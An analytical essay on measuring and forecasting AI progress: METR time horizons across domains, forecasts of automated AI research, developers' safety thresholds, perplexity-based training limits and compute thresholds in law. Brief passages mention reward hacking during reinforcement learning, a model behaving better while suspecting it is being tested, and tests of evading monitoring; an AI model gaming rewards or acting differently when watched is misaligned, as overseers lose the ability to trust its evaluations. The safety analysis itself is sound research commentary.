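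Cotra's own forecast was off by a similar amount. In January 2026 she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and thought it fairly unlikely to exceed 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The horizon of a working week reported for Astra in November falls between her two guesses, though METR had changed the tasks by then. The difference between 40 and 100 hours is only 1.3 doublings, which is again about five months.

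METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and then rose steadily, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time can therefore hide uneven progress. A forecaster who measures a new domain while its horizon is still a few minutes long could also overestimate later progress, because growth is easier in that range.

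### When another domain has a shorter horizon

In July 2025, METR compared horizons across domains. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use, such as finding and clicking the right button on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, according to a note by one of the original study's main authors (METR, 2026). The author attributes this partly to poor perception, and also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR found similar exponential trends at different levels in the domains it examined, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

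These levels are more than a year old, but the arithmetic still applies. If the horizon in another domain is one fiftieth of the horizon in software, it has to double about 5.6 times (log₂ 50) to reach today's software level. If both horizons double every four months, this takes about 23 months, and the other domain stays 23 months behind software. The result changes greatly if the two horizons grow at different rates. The table assumes that the software horizon keeps doubling every four months.

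| Doubling time in the other domain | Time to reach today's software level | Software's lead by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 17 months | 19 times |
| 4 months | 23 months | 50 times |
| 6 months | 34 months | 354 times |
| 8 months | 45 months | 2,500 times |

In the last row, the other domain needs 45 months to reach software's current level, and the delay grows by a month for every month of progress in software. The other domain would take 69 months to reach the level that software reaches a year from now, a delay of 57 months.

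Uncertainty about the starting level matters much less than uncertainty about the growth rate. If the horizons in two domains both double every four months, the domain with a horizon 40 times shorter lags by 21 months, and one with a horizon 100 times shorter lags by 27. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about the level by a factor of two and a half and still have a useful date, but a mistake about the growth rate causes a larger error the further ahead the forecast goes.

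METR's finding that trends were similar across domains supports the rows near the middle of the table. But every domain in that comparison had a benchmark that companies could train for. Teaching and negotiation are hard to score automatically, so there is less reason to expect AI to improve at them as quickly. Progress could also speed up suddenly if someone finds a good way to score them.

Some domains may not have a usable horizon. The method only works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly follow the hours involved, did not correlate with a model's success rate. The METR note says the reason is still unclear to its author. In a housing office, a ten-minute conversation with a tenant who fears eviction may well be harder for a model than a report that takes an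 employee two days. A curve fitted to such tasks could be flat or slope the wrong way, and its 50% point would then mean very little.

### From coding results to automated research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses METR's results to forecast when AI will automate AI research. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

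In outline, the group's model starts with the current coding horizon and its doubling time, and extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for an "Automated Coder", an AI that could take over the coding in an AI company. It then estimates how much this AI would speed up research, and how long it would then take to reach a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could automate all of AI research and development.

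*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about Claude Mythos Preview, shows how the inputs affect the forecast dates. With a horizon doubling time of one month and the other settings unchanged, the forecasting model gave January 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. With two months, it gave July 2027. The author thought the one-month case unlikely, and later results support that view. If the horizon had doubled every month, it would have passed 11,000 hours by the end of 2026, but the horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra in November was a working week.

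Another input is whether each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. Suppose the horizon starts at 40 hours, the first doubling takes four months, and automating a company's coding requires ten doublings, to about 20 years of full-time work. If every doubling takes four months, this takes 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, the total is 4 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / 0.1, or 26 months. If each takes 10% longer, it is 64 months.

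Past coding results barely distinguish these cases, because over two or three doublings a 10% change is smaller than the measurement error. The METR note reports that changing this setting alone can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. An argument for acceleration is that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This implies that doublings must get faster at some point, but does not show when.

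### Whether software is the right domain for this forecast

Most forecasts based on coding need a further argument that AI will make similar progress in other work. A forecast about automating AI research needs less of one, because AI researchers spend much of their time writing programs, running experiments and reading the results. Tasks drawn from software engineering and machine learning therefore represent their work fairly well. Such a forecast can also matter for other domains even if coding skill does not transfer to them, since automated researchers could work on robotics or on better ways to train AI to negotiate.

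On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best human experts. EconoTimes reports that METR estimates progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before, probably in large part because of AI.

But research involves different kinds of software work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) describes how the company's staff use coding agents. It estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, which serves a finished model to users.

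Programming has the lower score, even though both kinds of work happen on a computer in the same company. Inference code has to run very fast on particular hardware and fit into a large existing system, which may explain why good results on self-contained coding tasks carry over poorly. Staff also choose which tasks to give the agents. If they mostly hand over work they expect to succeed, the figures overstate what agents could do with the whole job.

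OpenAI's overall figure also looks low beside METR's. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours corresponds to a horizon of roughly three hours, while METR's tasks gave GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about 40 hours. With a doubling time of four months, that difference is a lag of 13 to 17 months. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's staff know their own systems and may finish a task in three hours that would take METR's contractors, who lack that knowledge, a day or more. Even so, the contractors' completion times are a poor guide to how soon a company could do without its staff.

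Judgement seems to be a bigger obstacle for models than any kind of coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests from the November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The first task is relevant to automating research because it is ordinary work at METR, though METR's staff may have been strict judges of proposals for their own job.

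The part of a job that AI speeds up least limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI makes 60% of a team's work ten times faster and does not help with the other 40%, a project takes 46% as long as before, so the team works about 2.2 times as fast. Making that 60% a thousand times faster would raise the overall speedup only to about 2.5. A trend in coding can therefore help predict when research will speed up but be a poor guide to when research will no longer need people, which is what a forecast of the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher has to predict.

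### Which forecasts depend on the choice

The choice of domain hardly affects a forecast about work that closely resembles the tested tasks. A forecast of next year's performance on well-specified programming tasks can use METR's trend directly, and errors in the human completion times will usually shift the predicted date by a few months. Mathematics had a similar horizon in 2025, so forecasts based on either domain would have given similar dates for the other.

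The choice of domains has little effect on the prediction that models will keep improving on a wide range of computer tasks. METR's trends are upward in different domains, and so is the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. A two-year lag between domains also matters little for predicting whether AI will do most office work before 2045, provided that the growth rates are similar.

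Forecasts of "general AI" are at the other extreme, because the list of required tasks largely determines the date, as the two Metaculus questions show. The choice of domains is also decisive when someone uses coding results to predict the automation of nursing, plumbing or management. For the housing office, a forecaster who assumes a fiftyfold gap with software and the same growth rate would expect AI to reach today's software level in late 2028. At half that growth rate, the date would be autumn 2030.

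More data from software cannot show which of those dates is better. The forecaster needs the growth rate for negotiation, and could start estimating it by giving successive models the same rent disputes every six months. People would play the tenants, and housing officers would judge the agreements. Two rounds would give only a rough rate, but it would be based on negotiation.

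## Safety thresholds and the domains that trigger them

The companies that build the strongest AI models also use capability results to decide when a model needs additional safety measures, such as filters on its answers or tighter security for its parameters. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires such measures.

Some safety thresholds are defined by a specific danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Evaluators checking this threshold need tasks from only that domain, so the model's results in law or music are irrelevant.

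Other thresholds concern general capability. One in the same policy depends partly on whether AI's "aggregate capabilities" are improving twice as fast as before. To check this, evaluators need a measure that combines many domains. A general threshold may catch a danger that nobody thought to list, but it gives little idea of what to protect against.

### The dangers that three companies track

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026) with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

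| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | Yes | Yes, along with radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI acting against its developer's intentions | Yes, for systems with access to sensitive assets | Under study | Exploratory approach |
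| Large-scale manipulation of people | No threshold | No threshold | Yes |

OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025, preferring to deal with it through rules on how customers use its models, but Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list that September.

All three lists omit several plausible harms. A government could use a model to read its citizens' messages and pick out dissenters. Thousands of hospitals could rely on one model and make the same mistake in the same week. Chatbots could make many vulnerable people more depressed or isolated. The companies address some of these harms in other ways. Anthropic, for example, points to its usage policy and its research on social effects. But no test result in these areas would trigger stronger safeguards under the three frameworks.

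Ease of testing also affects which domains a company tests within a single danger category. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security, and its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, the company tests only AI research, partly because that field is "more tractable to assess than capabilities in other domains". It also argues that faster AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. This second reason is better because it would still apply if robotics research became easy to test.

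### The case for a short list

Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, severe, new, hard to reverse and measurable. Harm is severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An engineered epidemic could meet all five conditions, while widespread translation errors would not be severe enough.

The condition that a danger be measurable is practical, because a threshold is more useful if people who disagree about AI can still agree on whether a model has crossed it. If a company promised extra safeguards once its model could "undermine democracy", its staff would have to argue at every release about whether it could.

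Each danger also requires specialists who understand how the harm could come about, tests that reflect it, and safeguards ready to use, and companies have a limited number of people who can do this work. Longer lists of dangers also produce more false alarms. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that a model has crossed a threshold, and the errors are independent. The share of harmless models that set off at least one alarm would rise from 19% with four tests to 64% with twenty. Staff might then start to treat alarms as routine.

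These are good reasons to limit the number of thresholds, but they do not show that the current lists contain the right ones. If a danger must be measurable to be listed, a severe one can be left off because it is slow or expensive to test. OpenAI reduces this problem by keeping a second list of dangers, including nuclear and radiological weapons, that it studies but has not set thresholds for. Mass surveillance could go on such a list without requiring a full set of tests before every release.

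### Virology questions and laboratory work

All three companies track biological weapons, but a test of biological knowledge can be a poor measure of the danger. *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting and colleagues, contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the experts.

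These results suggest that a novice with a chatbot would have something like an expert adviser. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt tasks in a real laboratory, either with AI models or with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

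The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. By a standard calculation, if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded more often on four of the five separate tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so we can infer little from the trial about those of late 2026.

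A written test can overstate the danger because it supplies a clear question. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which detail matters, and so may not ask about it. The novice also needs the right materials, and has to carry out the advice by hand and notice when something looks wrong. An expert can turn a good answer into a working experiment more easily.

Written tests can also understate the risk a model poses. A test that allows one answer to each question does not measure how much a model could help someone over several weeks of conversation, when it could look at photographs of each failed attempt. A model may get a low score because it refuses to answer dangerous questions, but answer them for someone who gets around its safeguards. Tests of knowledge also leave out other kinds of help, such as planning the work or running specialised software.

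Which test is more relevant depends on the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-funded team that could use a model in place of one of a few hundred leading specialists. Such a team may already have good laboratory skills and lack only expert judgment, so a trial with novices would be nearly irrelevant and difficult written questions might be a better guide. Skilled users are also a practical concern. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development.

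The most direct evidence for the threshold on less skilled users comes from tests that Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls threat simulations. Novices attempt a harmless version of the main steps of an attack, with and without a model, and evaluators compare their success. The trial by Hong and colleagues was close to this, but it took a summer of laboratory work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months in 2026. A company that waited for such a trial before each release would usually have a newer model by the time the results came in.

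Companies therefore rely on written tests to rule out dangers. If a model does badly on easy questions about a subject, it probably cannot guide someone through the hard parts, provided it was trying. This reasoning no longer applies once models do well. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers justify releases partly by showing an upper limit on a model's risk, and a saturated test cannot provide one. A high score on virology questions removes an easy argument that a model is safe, though it does not show that the model is dangerous.

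### Looking for acceleration in an index

Anthropic faced a similar problem with AI research. In February 2026, it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold then in force, and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like. The company has since supplemented its tests of particular research skills with a measure of how fast its models are improving overall.

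Anthropic's current policy treats the threshold as met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also treats the threshold as met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably in connection with automated research. This second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the increase.

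Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling each researcher's productivity might not double the rate, because progress also depends on things like computing power.

Anthropic measures the rate with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of reference notes, traces this use to the company's safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic plots its models' scores against time and looks for a steeper slope. According to *Epoch AI*, another page of the notes, the company's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.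 Because few results link the two sets of data, the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

Outsiders cannot check which domains these internal benchmarks cover, though the mix can affect whether a slope has doubled. Suppose a model normally improves by 10 points a year in every domain, then progress in software triples to 30 points a year while other domains stay at 10. If software makes up 60% of the index, the index rises by 22 points a year (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10), more than double the earlier rate, compared with only 16 if software makes up 30%.

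Giving software tasks a large share of the index is defensible here, because the threshold is about AI research and researchers do much of their work in code. But the policy refers to aggregate capabilities. If the slope of an index made up mostly of software tasks doubled, Anthropic would have good evidence that progress in coding had sped up, but weaker evidence that progress in other domains had.

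The result also depends on which models and dates the analyst compares. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, lists scores that Anthropic published in December. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 140 in February 2025, a rate of roughly 15 points a year. Between Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in August, the score rose from 169.9 to 174.6, or about 28 points a year, a little less than twice the earlier rate. Anthropic's unreleased models went from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November, or 42 points a year, almost three times the earlier rate. These comparisons between pairs of models are crude, but they show that the choice of models and dates can determine whether the speedup exceeds a factor of two.

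A steeper slope also does not show what caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, nearly double the previous rate. Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Anthropic's requirement that automation plausibly caused the change is therefore essential, although no benchmark can test whether it is met.

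### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, access to internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that progress at the company had nearly doubled since October 2025. This estimate relied on the slope of Anthropic's index and applies to well-specified tasks. METR also drew on other internal evidence to conclude that AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase.

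Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what it had left out. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

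Outsiders with good access reached the conclusion, so readers can give it some weight, but they cannot check the reasoning. The estimate also covers only "well-specified tasks", the kind of work that suits benchmarks. It does not show whether models are improving twice as fast at choosing a research direction or managing a team.

Anthropic decided in November that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two company documents from that week. A securities filing of 10 November bases the decision on expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says that Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card concerns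 a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

### Predicting text instead of solving tasks

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes a measure of general capability that requires no benchmark tasks. He argues that most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Developers could track how well a model predicts text and use the result in shared safety standards.

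*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate", so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 25% gives 1.39. The average loss over a long text is the model's prediction loss, also called log-perplexity, and a lower value means better prediction.

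OpenAI tested 13 of its models on text from its own code base that it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that had begun to produce major results in mathematics. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37%, 40%, and 47% for the correct token.

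Most of the improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Some of this acceleration may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text.

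Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model gives the correct token a probability of about 50%. He does not know what those capabilities will be and warns that "we may not be testing for them today". This is his best argument for using prediction loss, because a company can only test for dangers it has thought of, while the loss might indicate that something new is coming in a domain nobody has tested.

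He proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to go below a given loss until they had reached a specific safety milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Reaching each milestone would allow developers to continue to the next limit.

An internal OpenAI model had a loss of 0.732 in November. If the loss keeps falling at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, it will reach the first limit, 0.70, about two and a half months after that. The rate comes from less than a year of data, so the date could easily be wrong.

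Such a limit is weak because a loss has no obvious meaning for safety. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A model with a loss of 0.70 might be a much better research assistant, a much more dangerous one, or very little changed. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki acknowledges the measure is detached from practical evaluations.

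### Whether it matters that the text is code

Pachocki's measure needs no benchmark tasks, but someone still has to choose the text on which to measure the loss, and OpenAI chose its own code. If a developer trained its newer models on more code, their loss on code would fall faster, even if they were no better at predicting medical records or novels. Researchers have also found that models trained only on ordinary web pages can be unusually bad at predicting some other kinds of text.

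Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence that this matters less than critics feared. It covers 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each underlying model's loss on three mixtures of recent text (code, web pages and miscellaneous material), then used the loss and release date to predict the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

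Among models with the same loss, newer ones scored 6.9 points higher per year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. Improvements outside pretraining, mainly in reinforcement learning, therefore accounted for about 52% of the progress (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). The result was similar with all three mixtures of text. If it also held for the leading companies, a limit on loss would slow progress by roughly half at most.

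Loss on web pages worked about as well as loss on code, which helps answer the objection about code. But the models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and larger models predict almost any text better, so the three measures would agree to some extent anyway. Losses on single sets of text agreed less closely than losses on the mixtures. The study also does not include OpenAI's models, whose training on code may have increased much more sharply.

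Mathematics and programming probably make up much of the Epoch index, which Ivanov uses as the outcome measure, so the study shows that the choice of text matters little for predicting that kind of score. It does not show that any of the three losses would predict how well a model negotiates or comforts a patient. All three losses are also measured on written text, which leaves out whatever people never write down.

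Average loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 20, but one divides it into 20 tokens and the other into 40, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.5. Measuring loss per character would fix this, and Ivanov made an adjustment of that kind. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could easily create a shared set of text for every company. That body would then have to decide how much of the text should be code, which is again the problem of weighting domains.

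### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), welcoming the publication of OpenAI's data and adding Anthropic's own curve. The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for the strongest internal model. The two companies measured loss on different code, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

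Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The table gives his figures for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's index.

| Model | Prediction loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
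| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which scored 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss indicates the least it can probably do, but not the most. Safety decisions usually depend on the most a model can do, because the company has to show that it cannot do something dangerous.

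Kaplan also thinks developers could make their losses look worse while giving up almost nothing. They could change the last stage of pretraining or train the model partly on a different objective, then recover the lost performance through reinforcement learning. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones, and people may honestly disagree about whether a change in training is a trick.

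Kaplan argues that a company would find it harder to artificially lower its score on a capability index, because customers pay for the abilities the index measures. The company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. This argument is convincing for coding and office work, but less so for abilities that few customers want, such as knowledge of dangerous viruses, which a company could hide or remove without losing much business.

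The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. A mistake in how a training task is rewarded can teach a model to get high scores in ways its developers did not want. 机器之心 reports Anthropic's results from an automated check for misaligned behaviour in four models that went through the same training after pretraining. On a scale where lower is better, the score improved from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested, which may partly explain its better behaviour. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

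He proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding three other measurements: a capability index for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside each company would check the results on unreleased models. Anthropic has begun to publish some related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

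An index that scores finished models would show the jump from GPT-4o to o3, which loss does not. But someone would have to choose the benchmarks, a choice that Pachocki's measure mostly avoids, and outsiders cannot see most of the tests in Anthropic's own index. Companies would have to agree on the index's domains before they could agree on a limit, and a company that had invested heavily in coding would have a reason to argue for fewer coding tests.

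Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss despite its faults. They accept that reinforcement learning alone might be enough to automate AI research, and that developers could build up better training methods during a pause and use them all at once when it ended. But they think a flawed shared limit would still slow development and could be improved later. Kaplan's objections are mainly reasons to add other measurements, so they do not refute this view. They would be reasons to reject the limit altogether if it pushed companies so far towards reinforcement learning that the resulting models were more dangerous.

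### How laws define general and dangerous models

Legislators need rules that apply to models nobody has built yet, so they often count computing operations instead of choosing benchmarks. The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it does not list the tasks. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a simple indication that a model qualifies: the developer trained it with more than 10²³ operations, and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

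The Commission still has to make judgments about domains. Its guidelines say that a model trained only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training used 10²⁴ operations, because it performs a narrow set of tasks. This is sensible, but it relies on an intuitive idea of how different two tasks have to be to count as separate.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, which gives its developer additional duties. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users.

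California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. With a compute threshold, lawmakers don't have to decide whether mathematics or negotiation is a better sign of general capability. A developer can also estimate the number of operations before training begins, when there is no model to test.

The drawback of a compute threshold is that developers keep learning to train more capable models with fewer operations. Kaplan's article says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in one training run. A model below California's threshold does not count as a frontier model under SB 53, so its developer would not have to publish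 the safety report required with each new frontier model, however capable the model was.

If training becomes three times as efficient every year, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations two years later. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026. At that rate, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of progress, after which legislators would have to lower it again.

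Counting operations determines which models a law covers, but the law must also say which dangers their developers have to look for. Legislators have largely adopted the companies' choices. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the companies' safety frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with mass-casualty weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

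The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models names four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also asks companies to look for other systemic risks. Companies already have tests and staff for the four named risks, but they would have to develop tests and find staff for any others.
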